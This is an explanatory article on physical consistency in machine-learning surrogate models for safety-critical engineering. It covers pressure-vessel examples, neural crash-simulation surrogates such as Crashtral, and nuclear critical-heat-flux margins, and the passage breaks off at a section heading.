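# Physical consistency in machine learning for safety-critical engineering

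## What physical consistency means and why a safety-critical design needs it

In machine learning for engineering, a model is physically consistent if its predictions obey stated physical laws, within a stated tolerance, for a stated set of inputs. This matters most for surrogate models, which are fast learned models that replace a slow simulation, a physical test or an empirical formula. Engineers use surrogates to design cars, aircraft, buildings and nuclear reactors, where a wrong prediction can lead to a collapse or an injury. Many surrogates are neural networks, which can closely match their test data and still predict, for instance, that a pressure vessel weakens as its wall thickens.

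Researchers use the term "physical consistency" loosely. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 studies that combine physics with machine learning to detect faults and predict wear in machines. In some studies, physical consistency meant obeying fundamental laws. In others it meant matching known patterns of ageing (a worn part does not repair itself), or merely keeping internal quantities sensible, such as a crack length that never falls below zero. The reviewers found no common metric and judged the claims largely unverifiable for that reason. Researchers can make such a claim testable by specifying which law the model obeys, for which inputs and within what tolerance.

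### What a surrogate learns

*Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) describes a typical use of a surrogate. Carmakers shape the front of a car to limit the injuries of a pedestrian it hits. They test a proposed shape with a finite-element simulation, which divides a structure or fluid into small pieces and solves the physical equations on them. Each run takes hours, whereas the surrogate returns the injury figures in milliseconds. Its developers held back a fifth of their 1,800 samples to test it. A search program can use the surrogate to try thousands of candidate shapes, and engineers then simulate the selected ones in full.

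In the terms of *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), a surrogate is a mapping from a list of input features to a list of predictions, fitted to a set of training data. When the mapping is a neural network, it is a formula with a great many adjustable constants, called weights. The training data are pairs of an input xᵢ (say, the dimensions of a part) and the correct output yᵢ (its strength). A loss expresses in one figure how badly the network f currently fits them. The usual choice is the mean squared error:

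L = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of pairs. For each weight, a program computes whether a small increase would raise or lower L, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then measure the error on examples they held back. The training range is the region of inputs that the training data cover, and predictions outside it are extrapolations.

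L contains no physical law. It compares only values, not slopes, so a network can pass close to every training point and still oscillate between them. Because L is an average, a large error in a small region barely raises it. The same is true of the test error that developers report afterwards.

A flow model with a lower velocity error, the usual score, can still be worse at predicting the energy of the velocity fluctuations. In *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, Chakraborty and Chen (2026) used measurements of air flowing around a wing section to compare several forecasting networks. One had a lower relative error in velocity than their reference network (0.102 against 0.121) but a higher error in the energy of the velocity fluctuations (0.653 against 0.533). This evidence comes from only one wing section and 23 experimental runs. A global error figure can also overstate how well a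 surrogate captures the flow near objects, which is where an engineer usually needs the forces (*Where the Error Lives*, 2026).

### A vessel that seems to weaken as its wall thickens

Take a long cylindrical vessel with diameter D and a thin wall of thickness t, under internal pressure p. Imagine a cut along its length, through the axis. Per unit of length, the pressure pushes the two halves apart with a force pD, and the wall, cut in two places, holds them together with 2σt, where σ is the stress in the wall. The vessel bursts when σ reaches the strength of the material, at the pressure

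p = 2σt/D

With σ = 400 MPa and D = 800 mm, a 10 mm wall bursts at 10 MPa and a 10.2 mm wall at 10.2 MPa.

Suppose a surrogate errs by +2% at the first thickness and by −2% at the second, so it predicts 10.2 MPa and 9.996 MPa. The true slope is +1 MPa per millimetre of wall, but the surrogate's is −1.02 MPa per millimetre. An engineer who saw only the 2% error would probably be pleased with it. In general, if errors can reach a fraction e in either direction, they can reverse the apparent effect of any thickening smaller than 2e/(1 − e). For e = 2%, that is about 4.1%, or 0.41 mm on a 10 mm wall, and much of detailed design is done in steps of that size.

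A different surrogate always predicts 30% too much. It gives 13 MPa at 10 mm and 13.26 MPa at 10.2 mm, so its predictions rise with thickness as they should. A designer who needs a burst pressure of 12 MPa will choose a wall of 9.23 mm, and the vessel will burst at 9.23 MPa. This is an unsafe error, meaning one in the dangerous direction. A safety factor of 1.5 would easily cover the first surrogate's 2% error, but the 30% error would cut that factor to 1.15. The surrogate that breaks the physical law is therefore the less dangerous of the two here, and consistency with a law cannot replace accuracy.

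### The kinds of law an engineer can require

The second surrogate passes because this law requires only that strength rise with thickness. It would violate other laws. Five kinds of law are common in engineering, and they differ widely in how much they exclude.

A balance is an equality in which the mass, energy or force on one side must match that on the other. For the vessel, the force balance is pD − 2σt = 0. The amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy such an equation is its equation residual. The surrogate that is 30% high leaves a residual of 13 × 800 − 2 × 400 × 10 = 2,400 newtons per millimetre of length, so it fails this check immediately. Balances are the strictest requirement, but an engineer who can write down the complete equation and solve it quickly does not need a surrogate, so where one is used, the known balance usually determines only part of the answer.

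A bound limits the output to a range, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b. The stiffness E of a material mixed from two others, with stiffnesses E₁ and E₂ and volume shares v₁ and v₂, lies between the Reuss and Voigt bounds:

1/(v₁/E₁ + v₂/E₂) ≤ E ≤ v₁E₁ + v₂E₂

*Robust inverse material design with physical guarantees using the Voigt-Reuss Net* (2025) presents a network whose predictions always stay within the three-dimensional version of these bounds. But the bounds can be so wide that a prediction within them is still badly wrong. For equal parts of glass (70 GPa) and resin (3 GPa), they run from about 5.8 to 36.5 GPa.

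Monotonicity requires that an output only rises, or only falls, as a given input rises. For the vessel, ∂p/∂t ≥ 0 with all other inputs fixed. They must be fixed because thick steel plate often has a lower guaranteed strength than thin plate. In a set of real vessels, σ may therefore drop as t grows, so the law holds only when comparing vessels at the same σ.

A symmetry is a change T of the inputs that does not change the output, so f(Tx) = f(x). For example, if t and D both double, the burst pressure stays the same. The surrogate whose predictions are 30% too high also satisfies this symmetry.

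Thermodynamic admissibility forbids a model to create energy. In its common form for materials at constant temperature it reads

σ·ε̇ − ψ̇ ≥ 0

where σ is now the stress at any moment, ε̇ the rate of deformation and ψ̇ the rate at which the material stores recoverable energy. The work put in must at least cover the energy stored; the rest turns to heat. A model that breaks this rule describes a material that one could stretch and release in a loop to obtain free energy.

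A model can fit its data well and still be physically inadmissible. *Data Driven Modeling of Interfacial Traction Separation Relations* (2020) fitted five kinds of neural-network model to experiments on how an interface between two materials resists being pulled apart. All five had fitting errors below 5%. The network without any physical constraint had the smallest error but also the highest violation rate, which is the share of tested inputs at which a model breaks a stated law by more than a tolerance.

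### Why design is a demanding use

A surrogate model with a small average error is adequate for someone who only needs the strength of an ordinary vessel similar to hundreds in the training data, but a designer uses the same model differently.

Designers compare variants, so they need a surrogate to predict how the output changes with the design as well as the output itself. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, proved that a surrogate's output error and derivative error together control the error of an optimisation carried out on it. They then used surrogates to infer a hidden material property from noisy observations, with a program adjusting the property until the predictions matched the observations. With 512 training samples, a network trained in the usual way gave a result 42.76% off the reference solution, while a network whose loss also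 compared derivatives was 15.06% off. With 4,096 samples, the errors were 14.41% and 13.00%, so enough data nearly closed the gap, but every sample requires a full simulation. *Bi-fidelity Design of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Under Uncertainty Using Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar result for vibrating and other dynamical systems: an accurate predicted response does not guarantee an accurate design gradient, which determines the direction in which an optimiser moves.

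Optimisers also turn small errors into large ones by selection. A program that picks the best of many predictions selects partly for real quality and partly for errors that make a design look better than it is, even if the surrogate is unbiased. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) gives a bound on this effect. If a surrogate's errors average zero and have a typical size s, the expected over-prediction for the winner among N candidates is at most 2s√(ln N), and in some cases it grows at that rate. For the vessel, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.2 MPa and 10,000 candidate designs, the limit is about 1.2 MPa, six times the typical error. By the paper's lower bound, the expected over-prediction reaches at least 0.47 MPa in some cases.

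Ma and Zhao also constructed an extreme case to prove that a surrogate can have an R² (the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for) arbitrarily close to 1 and still select the worst candidate available. Their experiments on choosing settings and architectures for neural networks, where they knew the true quality of every candidate, gave less extreme results. Across 432 fitted surrogates, R² gave some guidance but was often a poor guide, and its rank correlation with the quality lost by using the surrogate to choose fell as low as 0.33 in some conditions.

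Engineering examples support this, though with complications. In *Multifidelity Graph Neural Networks for 3D Flow Prediction in Aircraft Design Optimization* (2026), an optimiser adjusted the camber and twist of an aircraft three times, twice using a neural network for the aerodynamics and once using a panel method, a simplified flow calculation. The panel method predicted the best result but had the largest errors when a more detailed simulation checked the final shapes. Since a panel method solves physical equations, the problem is evidently not limited to neural networks. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) reports car shapes that a surrogate predicted would have 30% less drag. Simulating 20 cars for each method compared gave average reductions of roughly 14% to 21%. Part of that gap arises because the surrogate predicted only the pressure part of the drag, while the simulation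 also included friction.

*Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the failure more directly in glider wing optimisation. Without constraints to keep it where the surrogate was reliable, the optimiser moved the wing into a region where it was not and produced degenerate shapes. The team prevented this by accepting only designs for which the surrogate's confidence signal stayed above a threshold in the flight conditions the glider would meet. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) uses a simpler constraint, limiting the distance between a new wing and its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data.

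Limits of this kind can exclude new designs, which tend to lie outside past data. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,405 wing sections from optimisation runs and measured how far each lay from the five nearest shapes in a large training set. They set a threshold distance that only 1% of the training shapes exceed. Almost all the new shapes (99.6%) exceeded it, and their median distance was almost seven times the threshold. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies this mismatch between the training data and the designs near the optimum as the dominant source of error when an optimiser has only a fixed set of past data.

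The main argument for physical consistency is that a required law can restrict predictions where there are no data, provided that something other than the data enforces it. Past data provide little information about a vessel that nobody has built, but the force balance still applies to it. *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow* (2026) examined a surrogate for blood flow that seemed to conserve mass. The network had learned this pattern from its training data, and neither its architecture nor its loss guaranteed that it would conserve mass for patients unlike those in the data.

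### Building a law in, and checking it

An engineer can bring physical knowledge into a surrogate at several points. *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four: the data, the architecture, the training and the final decision. Choosing suitable input variables takes the least effort. For example, a network that receives the ratio t/D in place of t and D cannot break the vessel's scaling symmetry. A hybrid model adds a learned correction to the output of an established formula, so it keeps the formula's slope as long as the correction does not overwhelm it. A developer can also add a penalty to the loss, which becomes L + λP, where P measures how badly the predictions break a physical law and λ sets the penalty's weight. In a physics-informed network, P is the residual of a governing equation. Some architectures make violations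 impossible. An extra step can also correct the model's output, for example by moving it to the nearest values that satisfy a balance.

A penalty is a soft constraint, which makes violations of a physical law rarer but does not exclude them. Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Integration of knowledge and data in machine learning*, note that soft constraints bring predictions close to the law only on average. A hard constraint is built into the network or its output step and makes the law hold for every input. Braun and colleagues explain that a hard constraint removes the functions that violate the law from the set a network can represent, while a penalty leaves them in the set and steers training away from them.

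Monotonicity, for example, can be built into a network as a hard constraint. Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. If no weight is negative and the curve never falls, raising an input cannot lower any unit's output, so it cannot lower the final prediction. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses this construction for material laws. For the vessel, the input would be 1/D instead of D, because burst pressure falls as the diameter grows.

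Hard constraints are often preferable for safety, but they have two drawbacks. First, they take more work. *A systematic comparison of hard- and soft-constrained physics-informed molecular machine learning* (2026) tested both kinds on the Clapeyron equation, which relates the rise of a liquid's vapour pressure with temperature to its heat of evaporation. It recommends hard constraints where consistency is a key requirement, and soft ones where the equation is too difficult to build into the architecture. Second, a hard constraint enforces a law even when the law is wrong, which is why Chen and Zhang would reserve hard constraints for accurate principles such as the conservation of energy.

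Unless a model's construction guarantees the law, the model has to be checked for violations, most simply by sampling. *Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates* (2025) takes its required directions of change from economics, but its procedure would suit the vessel equally well. It lays a dense grid over the inputs, compares neighbouring points that differ in one input, and counts a violation whenever the output moves the wrong way by more than one millionth. One such check made 100,000 comparisons and found no violation. A grid check cannot rule out violations between the points. With random sampling, if n independent samples show no violation, the violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rate may still not be zero, and optimisers are good at finding rare errors. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is so badly over-predicted that it always ranks first.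 A search through 1,000 random candidates will then choose such a design almost one time in ten.

The same tendency is useful for checking a model, because an engineer can use an optimiser to search for the input at which the model breaks the law most severely. Any violation found is a concrete counterexample, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Only formal verification can rule out violations, by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated region, and the proof covers only that property and region.

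Anyone who calls a surrogate physically consistent should therefore be able to state which law it obeys, over which inputs, to what tolerance, and on what evidence. For the vessel, a full statement might be that a proof shows predicted burst pressure never falls by more than 0.01 MPa as the wall thickens, for walls of 5 to 20 mm and diameters of 500 to 1,000 mm at fixed strength. The surrogate that predicts 30% too high would pass, so the accuracy of the predictions and the direction of their errors need separate evidence.

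Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, argue that validation should match the consequences of using the model, with looser standards for a preliminary study than for a safety-critical system in operation. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) allows engineers to use a surrogate to decide on small changes, such as the angle of a spoiler, but only for first screening when the whole underbody changes. It calls for full simulation or wind tunnel testing before almost any final sign-off on a safety-critical target.

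## Learning car crashes from simulations without imposing physical laws

Carmakers use simulations and then physical tests to make cars safe in a crash, and several developers now want to add a surrogate model as a first step. Physical tests are expensive because each one destroys a prototype. According to *CARCRASHNET* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Toyota said in 2010 that it ran more than 1,600 a year, at about $30,000 and 11 working days each. Engineers therefore test most changes in finite-element simulations. BMW runs thousands of these every week, according to NAFEMS's *your next bmw will be safer*. A full-vehicle run occupies hundreds or thousands of processor cores for hours. Mistral, a French AI company that announced a crash surrogate in December 2026, estimates that the most detailed models take up to 24 hours.

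Developers of crash surrogates mostly expect the networks to learn the physics from simulated examples, and do not impose an energy or momentum balance on the predictions.

### What a crash simulation calculates and how analysts check it

In a finite-element model of a car, the small pieces of sheet metal, or elements, meet at points called nodes, and a program called a solver calculates how every node moves. Elrefaie and colleagues write the governing equation as

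M ü + f_int + f_cont = f_ext

Here M holds the masses of the nodes and ü their accelerations. The forces f_int come from the deformed metal's resistance, f_cont from contact between surfaces, and f_ext from outside loads. The solver calculates the forces from the current shape, then the accelerations, moves each node slightly and repeats. Each time step must be shorter than the time sound needs to cross the smallest element, or the calculation becomes unstable. In steel, sound crosses a 10 mm element in about 2 microseconds, so a crash lasting 120 milliseconds needs some 60,000 steps.

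Such a calculation can go wrong without stopping, so analysts look at its energies. A rigid, fixed wall does no work on the car. The car's initial kinetic energy must therefore equal what it still has plus what has gone elsewhere:

E_kin(0) = E_kin(t) + E_int(t) + E_cont(t) + E_hg(t)

A 1,500 kg car travelling at 56.3 km/h has 183 kJ of kinetic energy. In a crash, most of that should become E_int, the energy that deforms the metal. If the total energy drifts far from 183 kJ, the solver has created or destroyed energy.

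The last term, the hourglass energy E_hg, is artificial. To save time, solvers often calculate an element's strain only at its centre. Some zigzag distortions leave the centre unstrained, so the element would not resist them. The solver therefore adds fictitious forces to suppress these distortions, and E_hg is the energy those forces absorb. Since no real metal absorbs this energy, a common rule of thumb is to keep it below 10% of the internal energy.

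Contact causes a different error. When one surface moves into another, the solver pushes them apart with stiff virtual springs. If the springs are too soft, or the solver misses the contact, parts pass through each other. Analysts can see this in the deformed shape, and negative contact energy often indicates it.

A simulation can pass all these checks and still differ from a real crash. Elrefaie and colleagues compared a run of the open-source solver OpenRadioss with the commercial solver LS-DYNA and with published physical tests. The run's peak internal energy was within 0.5% of LS-DYNA's, and its peak force on the wall was within 7.2%. Compared with the physical tests, the peak force was about 14.6% too high and its duration about 19.6% too short. Because these errors partly cancel, peak force multiplied by duration was still within 8% of the measured value, so a rough momentum check would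 probably have missed them. A surrogate that reproduced this simulation perfectly would have the same errors.

### Mistral's model of eight vehicles

Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but the tokens it processes are pieces of a car instead of fragments of words. Razzaq (2026), in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*, describes how the model cuts each part into patches of at most 128 neighbouring elements, which turns about a million elements into some 10,000 tokens. Each part also gets its own token, as does each spot weld, bolt, joint or glued seam. Patches and parts exchange information across the whole vehicle, while a joint's token exchanges information with the patches it holds together.

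The model builds its output from coarse to fine. It first predicts how each part moves as a rigid body, then corrects the motion of each patch, then that of each node. It also predicts the stress and the permanent (plastic) strain in every deformable element. The model can compute any moment of the crash directly, without stepping through the earlier ones. For a mesh of 20 million nodes, computing one moment takes 9 seconds on a single GPU.

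Mistral's researchers used OpenRadioss to run 55,049 simulations of ten public vehicle models, which took about 12 million core-hours. They trained their machine-learning model on 39,824 of these simulations, covering eight vehicles. Every run simulates a full-width frontal impact into a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h. Impact speed is one of the model's inputs, but the runs contain no information about how damage grows with speed because they all use the same speed.

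Mistral tested whether crash prediction improves with scale, as language models do, and reports that it improves with both more data and larger models. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), is the most accurate. Razzaq reports that the average displacement error for one pickup truck was 7.80 mm with 29 million parameters, 7.33 mm with 358 million and 7.11 mm with 1.5 billion, against 8.48 to 9.22 mm for SMART, the strongest rival network. The largest model was about 52 times the size of the smallest, but its error was only 9% lower, although a large model probably has less to gain when the data cover only one vehicle.

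The savings in data are more impressive. Mistral says that Crashtral adapted to a mesh finer than any in its training set with 18 times less data than a model trained from scratch needed. *Mistral跨界做物理基础模型，是要主攻工业AI赛道了吗？* (洗车日, 2026) reports that Crashtral reached a target accuracy on an unfamiliar truck after 44 simulations, while a single-vehicle model needed 108. A frontal simulation of a full vehicle typically takes 10 to 12 hours, according to DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*. At that rate, running 64 fewer simulations saves 640 to 770 hours of cluster time for each new vehicle.

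Deceleration injures occupants more than displacement does, and prediction accuracy depends on how deceleration is measured. In *Mistral Crashtral*, Schock (2026) reports that on 873 simulated pickup crashes, Crashtral's average error was 0.70% for the occupant load criterion, which estimates how hard the restraints must slow a passenger, and 5.65% for peak deceleration. SMART's errors were 0.82% and 7.37%, respectively. Unlike peak deceleration, the criterion smooths deceleration over time.

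Acceleration peaks are difficult for any model that predicts positions, because acceleration is the second derivative of position. A position error that oscillates with amplitude A and period T produces an acceleration error of amplitude A(2π/T)². An error of 1 mm that repeats every 20 ms is invisible in a picture of the wreck, but it produces an acceleration error of about 10 g.

### Smaller studies with more detail on their failures

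In *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025), Nabian, Chavare and colleagues from NVIDIA and General Motors simulated 150 variants of a frontal crash at 56 km/h, changing the thickness of 33 front-end components by up to 20%. They describe the work as vehicle-level crash dynamics, but the model is a simplified body-in-white, the bare metal shell of a car. Elrefaie and colleagues point out that it lacks the doors, interior, suspension and wheels.

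The networks predict the acceleration of each node, and a simple formula adds the accelerations up into velocities and positions. Predicted displacements at the footwells followed the simulation closely. Velocities were less accurate and accelerations the least accurate, which the team attributes to a loss that compares only displacements. They propose adding velocity and acceleration to the loss.

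They also compared ways of handling time. A network trained only on single steps from correct starting states accumulated errors when it continued from its own predictions. Training it over the whole crash, with its own predictions fed back in, reduced these errors. A network that computed each moment directly, as Crashtral does, was about as accurate and more consistent across test cases, although nothing in it links one moment to the next.

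The surrogate makes a prediction in seconds on one GPU workstation, while the simplified simulation takes about ten minutes. But training takes roughly ten days on eight GPUs (8,000 passes through the data at about 110 seconds each), long enough to run the simplified simulation almost 1,500 times in succession. The surrogate saves time overall only if engineers use it for a very large search, or if the simulation it replaces is much slower.

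CarCrashNet, a dataset by Elrefaie and colleagues, addresses some of the limits on data. It contains 14,742 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a pole and 825 full-vehicle simulations of a Dodge Neon, a Toyota Yaris and a Chevrolet Silverado. The full-vehicle simulations vary impact speed from 50 to 64 km/h, which raises a vehicle's kinetic energy by 64% from the slowest impact to the fastest. They also use two factors to scale the thickness of the front structure by up to 10%, but keep each vehicle's materials fixed. The bumper-beam simulations also vary the strength of the steel. In the pickup comparison that Razzaq reports, the team's surrogate, CrashSolver, predicted bending with an error of 0.92°, second to Crashtral's 0.71°.

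In May 2026, engineers at the carmaker SEAT and the testing company IDIADA published *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz et al., 2026), a study of side impacts. They ran 200 simulations of a car sliding into a pole at 33 km/h, varying the pole's position and the thickness and shape of the sill. They trained eight networks on 150 of the runs and tested them on 25. The best network had an average error of 3.20 mm and took 2.6 seconds per crash. The simulation takes about 15 minutes for the reduced model they used and 10 to 15 hours for a full industrial one.

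"Physics-aware attention" refers to a learned grouping, not an imposed physical law. The network sorts the nodes into 128 groups whose members tend to behave alike and passes information between the groups. The loss compares only positions and includes no equation of motion.

The team did add physical structure for contact. At each time step, a contact block searches the predicted shape for surfaces that have come close together, keeps a limited number of pairs per node and passes them to the network, which computes a correction. In one design, MeshTransolver, the block cut the average error from 13.60 to 4.13 mm. Without it, the network overestimated survival space, the distance left between the door pillar and the central tunnel, by an average of 46.0 mm, which is an unsafe error. Adding the block changed this to an average underestimate of 3.9 mm.

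A crash surrogate does not necessarily need explicit contact information. In the same study, the plain Transolver network received no contact pairs and still had an average error of 4.88 mm, with a survival-space bias of −2.8 mm. The contact block may therefore have helped more by correcting a weakness in one architecture than by supplying missing physics. Curtosi and colleagues say that they have not isolated the cause of the gain.

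A network that is safe on average can still make unsafe predictions. The most accurate network understated survival space by 4.2 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 10.1 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it would overstate survival space for about a third of designs, and an engineer would have to subtract about 12 mm from each prediction for 95% of them to be safe. Both estimates are rough because they are based on 25 test cases.

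| Source | Crash | Simulations | Error | What the reported figures check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razzaq, on Crashtral | Frontal, rigid wall, 56.3 km/h | 39,824 of eight vehicles | 7.11 mm on one pickup | Displacement, bending and occupant load against simulation |
| Nabian and colleagues | Frontal, rigid barrier, 56 km/h | 150 of one body shell | Displacement close, acceleration weak | Motion against simulation; no energy or penetration check |
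| Elrefaie and colleagues | Frontal, 50–64 km/h | 825 of three vehicles, plus 14,742 of a bumper beam | Simulated peak force 14.6% above physical tests | Forces and energies of the simulations |
| Curtosi and colleagues | Side, pole, 33 km/h | 200 of one vehicle | 3.20 mm | Displacement and survival space against simulation; no energy or penetration check |

### Physical checks on the predictions

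Most of the checks that analysts apply to a simulation are not reported for the surrogates. Neither Nabian and colleagues nor Curtosi and colleagues report an energy balance for their predictions or a count of parts passing through each other. Curtosi and colleagues do inspect the predicted shapes by eye, and they found that two networks with competitive average errors produced irregular, noisy surfaces. CarCrashNet stores the kinetic, internal, contact and hourglass energies of every vehicle run, so users can check the training data and have reference values for a surrogate. The figures quoted above for Crashtral are all errors against simulations.

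Several checks would need no further simulation. A program could find overlapping parts from the predicted positions and the sheet thicknesses, and the contact block of Curtosi and colleagues already performs most of that search at every step. Permanent strain, by definition, cannot decrease, but Crashtral computes each moment separately, so it could predict less permanent strain in a piece of metal at 60 ms than at 50 ms. A program could count how often that happens. Crashtral's outputs also allow a rough energy check. In the standard model of ductile metal, permanent deformation absorbs energy per unit of volume equal to the stress integrated over the permanent strain. The total over the volume of all elements must not exceed the kinetic energy the car has lost.

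### The case for scale and data

One argument for not imposing physical laws is that the training data already satisfy them, up to the solver's errors. A network that matched every position, velocity and stress in the simulations would satisfy the energy balance as well as the simulations do. On this view, a violation is a prediction error like any other, and more data will reduce it.

Imposing the equation of motion is also much harder for a crash than for a smoothly flowing fluid. Calculating the residual of M ü + f_int + f_cont = f_ext requires the internal forces, which depend on everything each piece of metal has undergone so far, and the contact forces, which require a search for touching surfaces. Computing these forces is most of what the solver does. The solver also takes tens of thousands of steps, whereas the network of Curtosi and colleagues predicts the state every 5 ms. A panel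 can buckle and strike another between two predicted states, so accelerations estimated from those states would leave a large residual even if the prediction were correct. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow*, discussed earlier, lists contact, material behaviour and sudden changes of state as reasons why crashes are hard to learn, and the same features make the equations hard to impose.

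Enforcing an exact energy balance is simpler but can conflict with the data. A reference simulation contains some hourglass energy, so a penalty that ignored it would push the network away from the simulation results it should reproduce.

Results so far favour adding crash data over pretraining on other physics. In a *SimpFlow* (2026) test on predicting the peak stress in a crashed car, a network trained from scratch had a relative error of 0.55 with 20 training cases and 0.12 with 80. Pretraining on simplified fluid flow lowered the error by 13.2% at 20 cases, raised it by 21.7% at 40, and made almost no difference at 80. Pretraining on geometry gave steadier results in car aerodynamics, where *Large Geometry Models Are Priors For Fast Physics Pretraining* (2026) reports needing 40% to 59% fewer simulations across three datasets. Carmakers have plenty of crash data, with BMW alone holding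 more than a petabyte, according to NAFEMS.

All this makes a good case for training on data when engineers vary a familiar car. It is much weaker for a new one.

### Unfamiliar structures and materials

When Mistral's researchers applied Crashtral to a pickup it had not seen, the error was 106.2 mm, which makes the predictions useless for judging how much room the occupants have left. Razzaq reports that the error fell to 16.9 mm after the model was trained on 100 simulations of that truck. With the model, engineers can run fewer simulations of a new vehicle, but they still need some.

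The dataset's 40,000 simulations cover eight vehicles, with about 5,000 variants of each, so the effective sample size for predicting how a ninth vehicle will behave is closer to eight than to 40,000. Luminary, another developer, trained its model Shift-Crash on 5,000 simulations of one car, the 2010 Toyota Yaris.

New materials may be a greater problem, because they can change how a part fails. A beam that folds absorbs energy over a long distance, while one that cracks may stop absorbing it almost at once. Nabian and colleagues model neither fracture nor stress, and they leave radically different geometries and materials to future work. Curtosi and colleagues exclude tearing and test only within the range of designs they trained on. A network trained only on folding has no examples of cracking to learn from, whereas a solver can calculate a crack if engineers give it a suitable material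 law. The network of Nabian and colleagues also returns a single answer with no measure of confidence, so it would not warn an engineer that a prediction was unreliable.

Imposing energy conservation alone probably would not have prevented the 106 mm error. Suppose the 1,500 kg car crushes by 0.6 m. To absorb 183 kJ over that distance, its structure must resist with an average force of 305 kN. A surrogate that predicted 0.7 m and 261 kN would balance the energy just as well and be 100 mm off. To choose between the two answers, it would need to know the strength of the actual structure, which the energy balance does not provide. An energy check would catch impossible predictions, such as 0.7 m at 305 kN, even for a vehicle that nobody has simulated, but it would do little to catch predictions that are possible and wrong.

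### From screening to approval

Mistral advises engineers to explore many variants with the surrogate, then run detailed simulations and physical tests on the most promising ones. These later checks are essential because of the selection effect described earlier. If 1,000 candidates had the same true survival space, and their predictions had independent, normally distributed errors like those of the best network of Curtosi and colleagues, the candidate with the highest prediction would appear to have about 29 mm more space than it really has. Simulating that candidate reveals the error, but it does not recover good designs that the surrogate wrongly rejected. Losing those designs makes the car heavier or more expensive but does not endanger anyone.

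Authorities already accept simulations in place of some physical tests. Elrefaie and colleagues report that BMW has described a "hybrid homologation" process in which officially recognised simulations replace selected crash tests at the same safety standard. EU type-approval law (Regulation 2018/858) allows virtual testing for listed requirements if the manufacturer validates its mathematical model against a physical test. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars star ratings for safety, uses manufacturers' simulations of far-side impacts, in which the car is struck on the side away from the occupant, and asks for physical sled tests to validate them.

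None of these surrogates has been validated against physical tests. Their errors are measured relative to simulations, and for the CarCrashNet run, the simulation's peak force differed from that of the physical tests by about 15%. A carmaker that wanted to submit a surrogate's prediction as evidence would have to compare the surrogate directly with crashed cars and show that the agreement still holds for the new design.

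## Correcting an established formula for the boiling limit in nuclear reactors

Since the 1960s, nuclear engineers have used formulas and tables fitted to experiments to predict when boiling water will stop cooling a fuel rod. A hybrid model keeps one of these formulas and trains a network to correct its errors, whereas crash surrogates learn everything from simulations. The hybrid approach works well for the simple heated tubes that supplied most of the data. In bundles of rods like those in a reactor, the result depends heavily on which formula the network corrects.

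### The boiling limit and the margin to it

A water-cooled reactor removes heat from its fuel rods by pumping water past them. Some boiling on the rods helps, because the bubbles carry heat away and stir the water. But above a certain heat flux (the power passing through each square metre of surface), vapour keeps the water off the rod and the cooling suddenly deteriorates. Engineers call this limit the critical heat flux. In pressurised water reactors, vapour blankets the rod, an event called departure from nucleate boiling. In boiling water reactors, where the channel holds much more steam, the thin film of water on the rod dries out.

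The fuel keeps producing heat when the cooling deteriorates, so the rod gets hotter until it can shed the same power. Its surface is hotter than the water by

ΔT = q/h

where q is the heat flux and the coefficient h measures how easily heat passes into the water. At 1,000 kW/m², a coefficient of 50 kW/m² per degree gives a difference of 20 °C. If the coefficient drops to 2, the difference becomes 500 °C. Such a rise speeds up oxidation of the rod's metal wall and can make the rod fail, as Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*. The wall is the first barrier that holds the radioactive material in.

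Designers therefore keep the heat flux well below the predicted limit. They calculate the ratio R of critical to actual heat flux throughout the core and look at the lowest value, which must exceed 1 by enough to cover prediction errors. The review guidance of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) contains a 95/95 criterion, which requires a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod stays below the limit in normal operation and in the disturbances expected during a plant's life. The probability accounts for the scatter of the model's errors, and the confidence level accounts for the uncertainty in estimating that scatter from a limited number of tests.

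Suppose that in 100 tests the ratio of measured to predicted critical heat flux averages 1 and has a normally distributed scatter with standard deviation s. The criterion then requires

R ≥ 1/(1 − 1.93s)

The factor 1.93 applies to 100 tests, and would fall to 1.645 if designers knew the scatter exactly. R must be at least 1.24 for s = 10%, but only 1.11 for s = 5%, so the hottest rod can run at about 12% higher heat flux in the second case. A more accurate model is therefore worth a lot of money. But if its errors are larger in the reactor than in the tests, the real margin is smaller than the designers think.

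### Two formulas, a table and a heat balance

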